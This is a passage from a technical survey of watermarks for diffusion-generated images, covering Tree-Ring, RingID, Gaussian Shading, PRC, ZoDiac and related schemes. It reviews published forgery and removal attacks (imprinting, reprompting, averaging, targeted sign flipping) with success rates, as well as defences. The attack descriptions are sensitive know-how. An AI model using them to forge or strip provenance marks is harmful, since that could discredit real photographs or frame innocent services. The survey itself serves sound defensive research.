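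An attacker can use the estimate for imprinting or reprompting. In imprinting, the attacker gradually alters an existing picture until the public model inverts it to noise similar to the estimate. This can put a generator's mark on a real photograph, as Müller and colleagues illustrate with a picture of the moon landing. In reprompting, the attacker uses the estimated noise to generate a new picture from any prompt. The service owner's detector may then find the original key in either picture.

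The table shows how many forgeries the Tree-Ring detector accepted at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column is for a different attack, which needs 5,000 pictures marked with the same key.

| Owner's model | Imprinting, short run | Imprinting, long run | Reprompting, one try | Reprompting, best of three | Averaging 5,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 100% | 100% |
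| SDXL | 72% | 99% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 55% | 84% | 87.5% | 99% | 93% |
| FLUX.1 | 12% | 23% | 12.8% | 35% | 90% |

The forgery works on PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1 even though their architecture differs from that of the attacker's model, but it transfers better between similar models. In the best-of-three figures, an attack counts as a success if any of the three pictures passes. These figures apply to an attacker who can query the detector or is willing to publish all three pictures.

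Imprinting visibly damages the picture. LPIPS, the perceptual measure of difference, was 0.16 after the short run and about 0.25 after the long run. PSNR after the long run was about 20 decibels, a typical error of 10% of the pixel range. Müller and colleagues consider the LPIPS scores acceptable except after the longest runs. They attribute the low PSNR largely to edges that move slightly, which changes many pixels without altering the content much. They suggest leaving faces and text unchanged to protect them. Reprompting avoids this damage because there is no original picture to preserve.

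*Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) found that Tree-Ring leaves a faint ripple in the finished pictures, which is much the same in all pictures with the same key. The averaging attack averages thousands of these pictures to blur out the content and leave the ripple. An attacker can then subtract the ripple from marked pictures or add it to others, as with the simple additive watermark. On FLUX.1, averaging was far more successful than imprinting and damaged the pictures much less, with an LPIPS of 0.017. FLUX.1's resistance to single-picture forgery therefore gives limited protection to a service that marks everything with one key.

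A threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject some genuine marked pictures that had been edited. When Müller and colleagues applied everyday changes such as compression, noise and slight rotation to genuine marked pictures, some of the resulting p-values were as high as those of the forgeries.

### Forgery without a denoising network

Jain and colleagues' attack needs even less than Müller and colleagues'. The attacker also has one marked picture, but uses only a diffusion model's encoder to alter an unrelated picture until its compressed version resembles that of the marked one. If the compressed versions are close enough, inverting them produces similar noise, so the attacker doesn't need to run the inversion.

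They tested 200 pairs of pictures. Depending on how much change they allowed, between 79% and 91% of the forgeries passed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and between 80% and 94% on version 2.0. As the success rate rose, PSNR fell from about 34 to 29 decibels and LPIPS increased from 0.17 to about 0.33.

These rates are not directly comparable with those of Müller and colleagues, because Jain and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.05 as a success, a looser criterion than a 1% false positive rate. They used the encoder from version 1.4 throughout, yet the attack worked slightly better on version 2.0, so the two versions probably compress pictures in much the same way. The tests do not show how well the attack works on an unrelated model such as FLUX.1.

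*SemBind* (2026), which proposes a defence, judges that this attack needs less computation than imprinting but succeeds less often and damages the picture more. The LPIPS figures support the claim about damage, since a very short run of imprinting on the anime model reached 94% success at an LPIPS of 0.12, but the PSNR figures suggest that imprinting does more damage. Both measures matter to someone who wants to pass off a forgery as an untouched photograph.

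The same methods can remove the mark. By running the imprinting attack in reverse, Müller and colleagues reduced detection to between 0% and 14%, depending on the owner's model, at an LPIPS of 0.18 to 0.28. Jain and colleagues removed the mark from 94% to 99% of pictures. The mark was hardest to forge on FLUX.1 but also easiest to remove there, with only 7% of pictures still detectable after a very short run. The low forgery rate on FLUX.1 may partly reflect a mark that survives the attacker's encoder poorly, in which case it is a doubtful advantage. Tamim and colleagues report that in WAVES, a 2024 benchmark, Tree-Ring withstood plain distortion fairly well but was vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

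### A reproduction on free hardware

In September 2026, Tamim and colleagues, at Northern University Bangladesh, repeated the reprompting attack on SDXL with the code that Müller and colleagues had released. The detector found the watermark in all six genuine pictures, none of the six unmarked ones and five of the six forgeries. Each attack took about five and a half minutes on a free online service with two older graphics processors.

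Six trials with a single key are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, which includes the 97% in the original study. The reproduction mainly shows that the attack needs neither expensive equipment nor the original team's help.

The median p-value was about 10⁻³⁷ for genuine pictures, 0.00002 for forgeries and 0.46 for unmarked pictures. The one forgery that failed matched the key no better than an unmarked picture. A threshold of 10⁻²⁰ would have accepted all six genuine pictures and rejected at least half of the forgeries. But these pictures had not been compressed or resized, and Müller and colleagues had already found that such changes close the gap between genuine and forged pictures.

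### How exact a forgery can be

Why forgeries should fall between the two groups is the subject of *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, a June 2026 analysis by Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They treat forgery as copying a signal through an imperfect channel. The attacker's model and the owner's model interpret the same picture differently, so the copied noise contains errors that extra computing time cannot remove. Their theorem puts a lower limit on the mean squared error D of the copy:

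D ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I_pen))

R is how much information the attacker can transfer, and σ² is the variance of the noise. D_irr measures the mismatch between the two models, and I_pen is the information lost because of this mismatch. As R grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but D_irr remains. The proof assumes that both models' estimates follow bell curves with the same spread, so it describes an idealised case.

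The measurements fit the theory. When the owner of an SDXL model inverted a picture marked with Tree-Ring, the mean squared error of the recovered noise was 0.405. After the picture had passed through the attacker's Stable Diffusion 2.1, the error was 1.222. Two unrelated noise arrays would differ by about 2, so the forgery keeps only part of the original noise. That part is often enough to trigger the detector, which adds up weak matches across hundreds of coefficients.

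The theorem therefore limits how exact a forgery can be, but an inexact forgery can still pass detection. Lee and colleagues measured forgery rates for imprinting of 83% on SDXL and 73% on PixArt-Σ, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

They use the remaining error to recognise forgeries. Their check compares all of the recovered noise with the starting noise of the original marked picture. It separated forged from genuine pictures almost perfectly when the attacker's model differed from the owner's. When the attacker reprompted with the owner's model, the AUC was still 0.955 for Tree-Ring. However, the check needs the original starting noise, and Tree-Ring's key determines only 2% of it. A service would therefore have to store the noise, or the random seed that produced it, for every picture and then find the right one to compare. Heavy editing can also make a genuine picture look forged.

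### RingID: more keys, but no protection from forgery

Using a different key for each user would make averaging harder and help trace a picture to the person who requested it, but Tree-Ring is poorly suited to this. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) reports a finding by RingID's developers that Tree-Ring's detector has trouble telling keys apart, so few are usable. According to a summary by Tamim and colleagues, this is because part of Tree-Ring's robustness comes from a slight change that the rings make to the overall statistics of the noise, rather than from the pattern itself. That change helps separate marked pictures from unmarked ones, but it doesn't help identify which key a marked picture carries.

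RingID, published in 2024, keeps the rings but brings the marked noise closer to ordinary random noise and allows many keys to be told apart. Its characteristic test is identification, in which the detector compares the recovered pattern with every key in a large pool and picks the nearest. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) adopted this procedure to compare other watermarks.

Better identification requires a stronger signal, which is also easier to copy. In the tests of Jain and colleagues, 100% of RingID forgeries passed, even with the smallest changes to the picture. The mark was harder to remove than Tree-Ring's, but it was sometimes visible in the original pictures, especially those with simple prompts. Lee and colleagues compared the two watermarks under imprinting, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the attacker's model:

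| Owner's model | Tree-Ring forgeries accepted | RingID forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | 83% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 73% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 63% | 0% |
| FLUX.1 | 14% | 1% |

RingID did much better on Stable Diffusion 3 and slightly worse on SDXL and PixArt-Σ, so its protection depends on how different the attacker's model is. An owner cannot rely on this protection, because an attacker can choose among many public models.

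### ROBIN: a mark added halfway through

ROBIN, the method of Huang and colleagues, adds the rings to the half-finished picture, once the content is settled, rather than to the starting noise. It then guides the remaining steps with a prompt optimised to hide the rings. The watermark can therefore be stronger without changing what the picture shows. The PSNR between marked and unmarked versions was 24.03 decibels, compared with 15.37 for Tree-Ring. Detection took 0.5 seconds, compared with 2.6 for Tree-Ring, because the inversion only has to go back to the point where the mark was added.

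Huang and colleagues tested ROBIN against the same six kinds of edit that Tree-Ring's designers had used. On Stable Diffusion, the average AUC was 0.983 for ROBIN and 0.975 for Tree-Ring. The Tree-Ring scores match the original paper's to the last digit, so Huang and colleagues probably did not measure them again. Both watermarks did badly when several edits were applied to an image at once. After three edits, the AUC was 0.759 for ROBIN and 0.699 for Tree-Ring, and after six it was 0.556 for ROBIN and 0.509 for Tree-Ring.

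The main experiments do not include forgery, and there are reasons to doubt that ROBIN would resist it. The detector still relies on inversion and has to accept inexact matches. The same optimised pattern also goes into every picture, which makes averaging possible. However, an attacker might have trouble guessing how far back to invert, and only a test could show whether this difficulty outweighs the weaknesses.

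### PGID: a second look at suspicious pictures

*PGID* (Duong, Lei and Lau, May 2026) changes the detector and leaves the watermark as it is. It builds on the idea of a watermark region. A forgery with an imprinted watermark started outside the region, and a picture whose watermark was removed started inside it, so PGID tries to push each picture back to where it started. It repeatedly inverts the picture part of the way and denoises it again, removing slightly more noise than it adds and steering away from the path that the suspect picture took the first time. It then runs a normal inversion and watermark test.

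The method has two settings. If a suspicious picture tests as marked, the owner uses the setting that weakens forged marks. If a picture tests as unmarked but seems stolen, the owner uses the setting that restores removed marks.

Duong and colleagues tested PGID against imprinting, with 100 pictures of each kind and Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the owner's model. Without PGID, the Tree-Ring detector accepted 99% to 100% of forgeries. With PGID, it accepted 2% to 12%, depending on the cover pictures, the attacker's model and the length of the attack, and still recognised 96% of genuine marked pictures. After removal attacks, PGID raised the detection rate from 10–25% to at least 99%.

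Longer attacks weakened the protection against forgery. When the attacker's model was identical to the owner's, the share of accepted forgeries rose from 2% to 7% on one set of photographs and from 6% to 12% on another. On PixArt-α, a model with a different architecture, it rose from 10% to 23%, although that test used only 30 pictures of each kind.

The excellent results for removal may be partly due to the particular attack. Imprinting in reverse pushes the recovered noise towards the opposite of the original, so it does more than erase the rings. After the longest attack, the AUC without PGID was 0.14, so the attacked pictures usually matched the key worse than unmarked pictures did. The attack therefore leaves a trace, and it is unclear whether PGID would recover a mark that an attacker had simply erased.

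The main tests also leave out reprompting. PGID can move an imprinted photograph back towards its unmarked original, but it may have little effect on a reprompted picture, which was generated from the copied noise and never had an unmarked original. The tests don't include an adaptive attack either, where the forger would alter the picture until it passes the second test as well. PGID's length alone is not much of an obstacle to this, because PGID is a longer chain of the same kind of computation that attackers of DiffPure learned to differentiate.

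### Tying the mark to the content

Forgery is worthwhile because the same rings are valid on any picture, and none of these replies changes that. Jain and colleagues suggest hiding a message that describes the picture's content, so that the owner can check whether the message matches the picture. *SemBind* similarly trains a network to link the mark to what the picture shows. Noise copied from a picture of a cat should then not pass as a valid mark on a photograph of the moon landing.

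Duong and colleagues object that such marks can still be removed. For a provenance claim, removal matters less than forgery, because a missing mark proves nothing anyway, while a forged one can be used to discredit a real photograph or blame an innocent service. Linking the mark to the content would probably help less against a forger who changes only a detail, such as one face in a crowd, because the altered picture still shows much the same scene.

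## Gaussian Shading and PRC: watermarks in encrypted starting noise

Tree-Ring overwrites part of the starting noise with a fixed pattern. This leaves the noise slightly less random than usual, and the basic version has no room for a message. Two methods from 2024 use cryptography to avoid both problems. Gaussian Shading hides a 256-bit message, such as a user's ID, in noise that looks ordinary in any single picture. With the PRC watermark, the noise looks ordinary across any number of pictures, as long as a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. These guarantees cover who can detect the mark but not whether it can be removed, and later work has found ways to remove both marks with few resources.

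### A message in the signs of the noise

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) first repeats the message. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values, so a 256-bit message fits 64 times at one bit per value. A stream cipher then encrypts the copies. It uses a secret key to generate a long sequence of random-looking bits and flips each message bit where that sequence has a 1. Without the key, nobody can tell the result from random bits.

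Each encrypted bit decides which half of the bell curve one noise value comes from, the negative half for 0 and the positive half for 1. If i is the bit and u is a new random number between 0 and 1, the noise value is

z = Φ⁻¹((u + i) / 2)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With u = 0.6, a 1 gives Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 and a 0 gives Φ⁻¹(0.3) = −0.52. Because the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, (u + i)/2 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Feeding such a number into Φ⁻¹ is a standard way to draw ordinary Gaussian noise, so the marked noise has exactly the right distribution.

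To read the message, the owner inverts the picture with an empty prompt, takes the sign of each noise value and decrypts the resulting bits. The owner then takes a majority vote over the 64 copies of each message bit.

### What goes wrong when a key is reused

Suppose the first four encrypted bits are 1, 0, 0, 1. The noise for one picture might begin 0.84, −0.52, −1.20, 0.31. If the owner uses the same key and message for a second picture, the cipher produces the same bits, and the noise might begin 0.12, −1.45, −0.33, 1.07. Each sequence looks like ordinary noise, but the signs are + − − + both times. Over many pictures, the average at each position approaches +0.80 or −0.80 instead of zero, so anyone who can invert the pictures to recover their noise can find the pattern without the key.

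Using Gaussian Shading with a single key also makes the pictures more alike. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, generated 100 pictures for each of ten prompts. The average LPIPS distance between them was 0.757 without a watermark and 0.650 with Gaussian Shading. In the watermarked pictures for one prompt, a rose breaking through ice, the flower was always in the same place.

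Yang and colleagues reported no loss of quality. According to Gunn and colleagues, Yang's published code seems to have generated a new key for every picture in that test. A service that did the same would have to work out which key to try each time it checked a picture.

### Counting false positives with coin tosses

When the owner decrypts the signs from an unmarked picture, the resulting bits have nothing to do with the message. Each matches with probability one half, so the number of matches follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 256 coin tosses. The probability of at least m matches is

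P(m) = 2⁻²⁵⁶ · Σ C(256, i), summed from i = m to 256

where C(256, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of 256. An unmarked picture matches 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The probability of 166 or more matches is about 1.2 in a million, and for 167 or more it is 0.6 in a million. A detector that requires 167 matches, or 65% of the bits, therefore has a false positive rate below one in a million.

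Tracing a picture to a user needs a stricter threshold. With N users, the owner compares the recovered bits with N messages, so the chance of a false match is roughly N times higher. For a million users, each comparison needs a false positive rate of about 10⁻¹², which means at least 184 of the 256 bits (72%) must match. This threshold still misses few watermarked pictures, because they match about 249 bits on average even after editing.

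Yang and colleagues checked the formula on 50,000 unmarked photographs and found close agreement. That sample is too small to test rates as low as one in a million directly, but the theory is better justified than Tree-Ring's p-values because the randomness comes from the cipher rather than from an assumption about pictures. However, the rate is an average over possible keys. Under a fixed key, a photograph that matches by chance will match every time someone uploads it.

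### Results under ordinary editing

The 2024 tests covered nine kinds of edit. These are some of the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, with both detectors set to a false positive rate of one in a million:

| Edit | Tree-Ring detected | Gaussian Shading detected | Message bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| JPEG compression | 99.4% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Blur | 99.7% | 100% | 98.6% |
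| Crop | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Added noise | 7.7% | 99.5% | 95.9% |
| Change of brightness | 9.2% | 97.9% | 95.3% |
| Average of all nine edits | 79.5% | 99.6% | 97.2% |

The paper gives Tree-Ring's average as 90.6%, but its figures for the nine edits average 79.5%. The higher number comes from adding the score for unedited pictures to the total and still dividing by nine. Gaussian Shading's average does not have this error, so its lead over Tree-Ring is larger than the paper states.

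Much of the robustness comes from repeating the message. *OSI* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test without repetition, and inversion recovered the signs of 85.6% of the noise values in unedited pictures and 66.2% in edited ones. With 64 copies of each bit, accuracy on edited pictures rose to 97.3%. A vote among 64 copies would be right more than 99% of the time if the errors were independent, so the errors probably cluster in badly damaged pictures or areas.

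Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the owner's diffusion model but not the key. This attacker inverts a picture, flips the signs of randomly chosen noise values and generates the picture again. The message remained readable if the attacker flipped fewer than 40% of the values, and flipping more changed the picture considerably.

### PRC: new signs for every picture

Christ and Gunn addressed the problem of key reuse in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string, the codeword, from which a decoder can recover the message even if some bits change. In a pseudorandom code, or PRC, the codewords also look like random bits to anyone without the key. The encoder draws a new codeword each time, even for the same message and key.

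Gunn and colleagues use a codeword to set the signs of the starting noise. They draw ordinary Gaussian noise y, keep the size of each value and replace its sign:

z_i = c_i · |y_i|

where c_i is +1 or −1, according to the codeword.

The key contains thousands of secret parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in the noise, three in most experiments. After the detector undoes a secret set of sign flips, the signs at those three positions almost always multiply to +1 in a marked picture, but only half the time in an unmarked one. The signs at any one or two of these positions look random, so an outsider has to find the right three together. The detector has every check and tests whether more of them hold than expected by chance. Gunn and colleagues prove that, for any picture made without knowledge of the key, the detector's false positive rate cannot exceed a limit set by the owner.

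Parity checks are more fragile than repetition, because one wrong sign spoils a whole check. The main experiments use nearly 16,000 checks. If inversion recovers 85.6% of the signs and the errors are independent, about 66% of the checks hold. If it recovers only 66.2%, as in the edited picture, 51.5% hold. In an unmarked picture the share varies by about 0.4 points around 50%, so the mark is still detectable, but only narrowly. With seven positions per check, the shares fall to 54% and 50.02%, and the mark in the edited picture is lost.

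*Gaussian Shading++* (2025) combines the two methods. It uses a PRC to store a 32-bit seed in the noise, so the encryption can vary from picture to picture under one key. If the seeds are random, there is an even chance that two of the first 77,000 or so pictures share one, but an occasional repeat reveals far less than using the same signs every time.

### What the proof assumes

The undetectability theorem concerns an attacker who doesn't have the key but can request many pictures and choose each prompt after seeing the earlier results. For any efficient method of telling marked pictures from unmarked ones, the advantage over guessing shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of noise values. The watermark is as undetectable as the code because anyone can run the image generator on a given array of noise, so a method that recognised marked pictures would also distinguish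 codewords from random bits.

The code's security depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN), which is to recover a secret string of bits from a long list of clues. Each clue consists of a random selection of the bits and an answer for whether their sum is odd or even, but a fixed share of the answers are wrong. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would reveal the secret. The proof assumes that, with the errors, even distinguishing the answers from random ones takes more than about 2^√λ steps, where λ is the length of the secret. This assumption is unproven, but cryptographers continue to build on it, for example in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026).

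If the assumption holds, no quality measure that a computer can calculate efficiently will show a difference. The measurements fit this. FID, which scores how far a set of pictures is from a reference set (lower is better), was 63.5 without a watermark, 63.7 with PRC and 69.9 with Gaussian Shading under one key. Gunn and colleagues also trained a classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It did no better than guessing on new PRC pictures, but learned to recognise every other watermark they tried.

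### How large the security margin is

The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but Stable Diffusion's n is fixed at 16,384. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can find a parity check by brute force in roughly n^(t−1) steps, where t is the number of positions per check. The attacker needs marked pictures but no part of the key. For t = 3, the search takes about 2²⁸ (270 million) steps, which a computer can do quickly, so they warn against using the scheme where undetectability is critical. For t = 7, it takes about 2⁸⁴ steps, but the mark tolerates far less editing.

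Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present faster attacks in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. Their attacker has the public key, which lets a generator embed marks but not detect them. The main attack splits each unknown parity check into two halves, lists candidates for each half and looks for pairs that fit together. For the image watermark, this takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations at every setting from t = 3 to t = 7, whereas cryptographers usually aim for systems that take 2¹²⁸ operations to break. A processor that performs a billion operations a second would finish the attack in less than a day.

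A second attack exploits a flaw in how the software generates keys, which can make two positions in the noise carry the same bit before errors. A third removes the watermark by working out which signs in the noise are already wrong and flipping others. Random flips are less effective because they correct some of the existing errors. If a fifth of the signs are wrong and an attacker flips a fifth at random, 32% end up wrong, compared with 40% if the attacker avoids the existing errors. Wang and colleagues estimate that this attack on the image watermark takes fewer than 2⁶⁰ operations.

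In Gunn and colleagues' system, the provider keeps the whole key secret, so these attacks would first require a leak. The attacks matter more if several companies embed watermarks that one authority checks, because each company would need the public key. Wang and colleagues propose better settings and a new way to generate keys, but conclude that PRC watermarks still do not reach 128-bit security.

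### Removal is a separate question

PRC's robustness was shown by experiment. Gunn and colleagues tested it against ten kinds of attack, including regeneration, at a false positive rate of 1%, much looser than the one in a million used for Gaussian Shading. No attack brought detection below 99% without raising FID above 70. Heavy JPEG compression reduced detection to 94%, but visibly blurred the images. Undetectability helps against attackers who train their own copy of the detector and then fool it, because training the copy fails, but it doesn't help against attacks that need no such copy.

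*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works on both PRC and Gaussian Shading. The attacker knows the watermarking method but not the key. Both detectors read the signs of the noise values, so the attacker knows that values close to zero need the smallest change to flip. Flipping a fifth of the signs with random noise requires a standard deviation of 0.73, while flipping only the fifth of the values closest to zero takes a typical change of 0.13. Under some settings, the attack needed 15 times less distortion than random noise, and the altered noise kept its normal distribution.

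As a defence, Lee and colleagues rotate the noise in a secret direction, so that attackers no longer know which change will flip a sign. They prove that, for codes that meet certain conditions, no attack on the starting noise can do better than adding random noise. Random noise can still harm the watermark, and a more basic limit remains.

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that no watermark of this kind can survive an attacker who can change more than half of its bits. Such an attacker can replace every bit with a random one, which changes about half of them and leaves a random string that a detector must reject to avoid false positives. Suitable codes exist when the attacker can change less than half of the bits.

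An ordinary edit can reach this limit. Francati and colleagues found that cropping and resizing a PRC picture made about half the signs wrong and consistently stopped the decoder from recovering the message, although the picture looked intact. The ten attacks tested by Gunn and colleagues did not include cropping, rotation or flipping. Their detector tolerates more errors than the decoder, but it can't find the watermark either when half the signs are wrong, because the signs then carry no information about it.

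Gaussian Shading has the same weakness, since its detector also relies on each value being in a particular place. *OptMark* (Xing, Ci and colleagues, 2026) notes that flipping a picture horizontally disrupts the order of its parts and so defeats the watermark. The 2024 tests detected the watermark in every cropped picture, probably because the remaining part stayed where it was. An owner could try several alignments when checking a picture, but each attempt is another chance of a false positive.

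As with Tree-Ring, a forger can copy the noise of a marked picture, and encryption does not prevent this either, because the forger does not need to decrypt the noise to copy it. Yang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that someone could frame an innocent user in this way.

### Random noise as its own mark

Some methods add no pattern or message to the starting noise, because random noise is already distinctive. Two unrelated arrays of 65,536 values, the number in SDXL, almost never have a correlation above about 0.02 or below about -0.02. According to the 2026 study of forgery by Lee and colleagues, the noise that an owner recovers from a genuine picture stays closely aligned with the original. An owner who has kept the random seed can therefore recognise the picture, and the starting noise keeps exactly the distribution the model is designed for.

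As with the forgery check in that study, the owner first has to find the right seed. WIND, introduced in *Hidden in the Noise*, divides the noise arrays into groups and adds a Fourier pattern that identifies the group. The detector reads the pattern, then compares the picture only with noise from that group. This reduces the search, but the added pattern alters the noise. According to Xing and colleagues, WIND also has too little capacity for a long message.

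NoisePrints, from 2025, is designed to let creators prove authorship by keeping the seed secret and revealing it in a dispute. A one-way function turns the seed into the starting noise, so a rival who recovers the noise from the picture still can't work out a seed that produces it. Because the starting noise is correlated with the finished picture, a third party can check the claim without inverting the picture or having access to the creator's diffusion model. The method doesn't help a platform label unknown uploads, because the platform has no seed to check.

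### Faster and more accurate recovery

All the sign-based watermarks depend on how well the detector recovers the noise. The usual inversion runs the diffusion network 50 times to estimate the noise's exact values, although the detector mostly needs their signs. Chen and colleagues trained a network, OSI, to predict the signs in a single pass. They trained it on pictures they had generated from about 72,000 prompts, so they knew the correct signs, and they edited some of the pictures during training.

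Reading a mark took 0.06 seconds, down from 1.52. At that speed, one data-centre GPU could check a million pictures in 17 hours instead of nearly 18 days. The share of message bits read correctly from edited pictures also rose, from 97.3% to 99.4% for 256-bit messages and from 87.8% to 94.9% for 1,024-bit messages.

Information theory gives the longest message that an ideal code could carry. If a share p of the signs is correct and the errors are independent, each sign can carry

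1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. In edited pictures, OSI raised p from 66.2% to 73.6%. The limit for the whole array therefore rises from about 1,260 bits to 2,750, so a modest gain in accuracy more than doubles the capacity.

In *FARI*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with much less training. They observed that the path from picture to noise is straighter than the path from noise to picture, so one large step can replace many small ones. After about 20 minutes of fine-tuning on a single GPU, their one-step inversion read watermarks in edited pictures more reliably than the 50-step version. It was slightly less exact on unedited pictures, but this made almost no difference to detection. The fine-tuning produces a small add-on that the owner switches off during generation, so picture quality stays the same.

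Both methods make recovery more robust to edits like those in their training. GaussMarker (2025) changes the mark instead. Yang and colleagues describe it as combining a Tree-Ring pattern with a Gaussian Shading message to offset their weakness against geometric changes.

Better inversion helps forgers as well as the owner, because a forger also needs an accurate estimate of the noise. The code and trained models for FARI are public. A detector that runs in one pass is easier to attack with gradients than one that runs a network 50 times. The OSI tests use the same nine ordinary edits as Yang and colleagues did in 2024, so they do not measure this risk.

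### A second mark late in generation

OptMark, by Xing and colleagues, adds two marks that together carry a 48-bit message. It adds a structural mark to the starting noise, meant to resist regeneration, and a detail mark at the 15th of 20 denoising steps, meant to survive cropping, rotation and colour changes.

The detector uses DINO, a public image-recognition network, to turn the picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, without inverting the picture. It multiplies this list by each of 48 fixed patterns, one per bit, and adds up the products. The sign of each sum gives the bit, much as in the simple additive watermark. During generation, OptMark adjusts both marks until the finished picture produces the right signs even after random edits. To save memory, it computes the gradients with the adjoint method, as DiffPure did.

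Xing and colleagues tested colour changes, geometric changes, local editing and regeneration, and report that OptMark was considerably more robust than earlier multi-bit watermarks. However, it needs far more computation, because it optimises the marks separately for each picture in 1,200 rounds, and each round runs the whole generation process. A picture that normally takes 20 denoising steps therefore takes at least 24,000, too many for a busy image service. Because DINO is public, an attacker can also compute gradients through most of the detector and lacks only the 48 patterns.

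## ZoDiac: watermarking existing pictures with a diffusion model

Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and PRC write their marks into the starting noise, so they work only on pictures that a diffusion model generates. *Attack-Resilient Image Watermarking Using Stable Diffusion* (Zhang, Bearfield and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) extends the idea to existing pictures, such as those of a photographer or a museum. Its method, ZoDiac, searches for starting noise that contains a watermark and still leads Stable Diffusion to nearly the same picture. The mark survives most everyday edits, but with the standard settings the detector wrongly flags about one unmarked picture in sixteen. Because the mark survives edits, it cannot show whether anyone has altered the picture.

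### From a finished picture to marked noise

Many different noise arrays lead to pictures that look the same to a person, which leaves ZoDiac room to choose one with a mark. It first estimates the picture's starting noise by DDIM inversion, then overwrites some of the long waves with a secret ring pattern, as Tree-Ring does. Stable Diffusion would turn this noise into a noticeably different picture, so ZoDiac adjusts the noise over as many as 100 rounds to reduce

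L = L₂(x, x̂) + 0.1 · L_s(x, x̂) + 0.01 · L_p(x, x̂)

Here x is the original picture and x̂ is the one that the model generates from the marked noise. L₂ is the distance between their pixel values. L_s is based on SSIM, a score for structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures, and L_p compares the two pictures with a neural network. ZoDiac writes the rings into the noise again in every round, so the search changes only the rest of the noise. The model's weights stay the same. The search takes dozens of rounds when it starts from the noise found by inversion, but hundreds when it starts from random noise, which also gives a worse picture.

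The last step blends the result with the original:

x̄ = x̂ + γ · (x − x̂)

ZoDiac picks the smallest γ between 0 and 1 that brings the SSIM to 0.92. A larger γ keeps the picture closer to the original but weakens the watermark. At this setting the PSNR is 29 to 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3% of the pixel range.

Marking one picture on a workstation GPU took about four minutes with 50 denoising steps and 45 seconds with one. The detector works like Tree-Ring's and, with the standard setting, reports a mark when the p-value is below 0.1.

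### Results on photographs, generated pictures and paintings

Zhang and colleagues tested 500 pictures from each of three collections: MS-COCO (photographs), DiffusionDB (AI-generated pictures) and WikiArt (artworks). They applied ten attacks singly, then all of them in a row, with and without rotation. These are some of the detection rates:

| Attack | MS-COCO | DiffusionDB | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
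| None | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness halved | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 99.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Added noise | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Compression by a neural network | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Regeneration | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 53.8% | 55.8% | 47.8% |
| All except rotation | 51.0% | 54.8% | 53.0% |
| All ten | 7.2% | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| *Unmarked pictures flagged* | 6.2% | 5.0% | 6.4% |

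The paper's abstract gives a detection rate above 98% after attack, which holds for nine of the ten individual attacks but not for rotation or combinations of attacks. When all ten attacks are applied together, the detector flags marked photographs barely more often than unmarked ones.

The result for regeneration was the most notable in 2024. On MS-COCO, the same attack left six older watermarks with detection rates between 0% and 48%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the repeated denoising during embedding makes the mark robust. Their measurements support this only in part, since denoising clearly helps but repeating it adds little. Detection after regeneration was 71.2% when they embedded the mark with the model's encoder and decoder alone, 97.0% with one denoising step, and 98.8% with 50 steps.

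### A million unmarked photographs

At a false positive rate of 6.4%, the detector would wrongly flag 64,000 of a million unmarked photographs. If the collection also held 1,000 marked pictures, at most one alarm in 65 would be genuine. Someone checking a single disputed picture may accept this error rate for a first hint, but an agency searching the web for its photographs could not.

A stricter threshold greatly reduces false positives. When the detector required a p-value below 0.01, the false positive rate was 0.4% on all three collections, or 4,000 false alarms per million unmarked pictures. Detection after regeneration was still between 90.2% and 94.4%. But only 17% to 19% of marks survived the combination without rotation, so the figure of about 50% depends on the loose threshold. The 0.4% is also uncertain because it represents only two pictures out of 500. Its 95% confidence interval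 runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%, or 500 to 14,000 false alarms per million.

To counter rotation, the owner can turn a suspect picture through a full circle in small steps and run the detector at each angle. With steps of 5 degrees, detection of rotated pictures rose to 99.8%, but the detector also flagged 67.6% of unmarked ones. With the stricter threshold, it flagged 3.4% of unmarked pictures and still found 99.2% of the marks. The test rotated pictures by exactly 90 degrees, a multiple of every step size tried, so the search always included the exact correction.

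### Attacks by outsiders and by people who know the method

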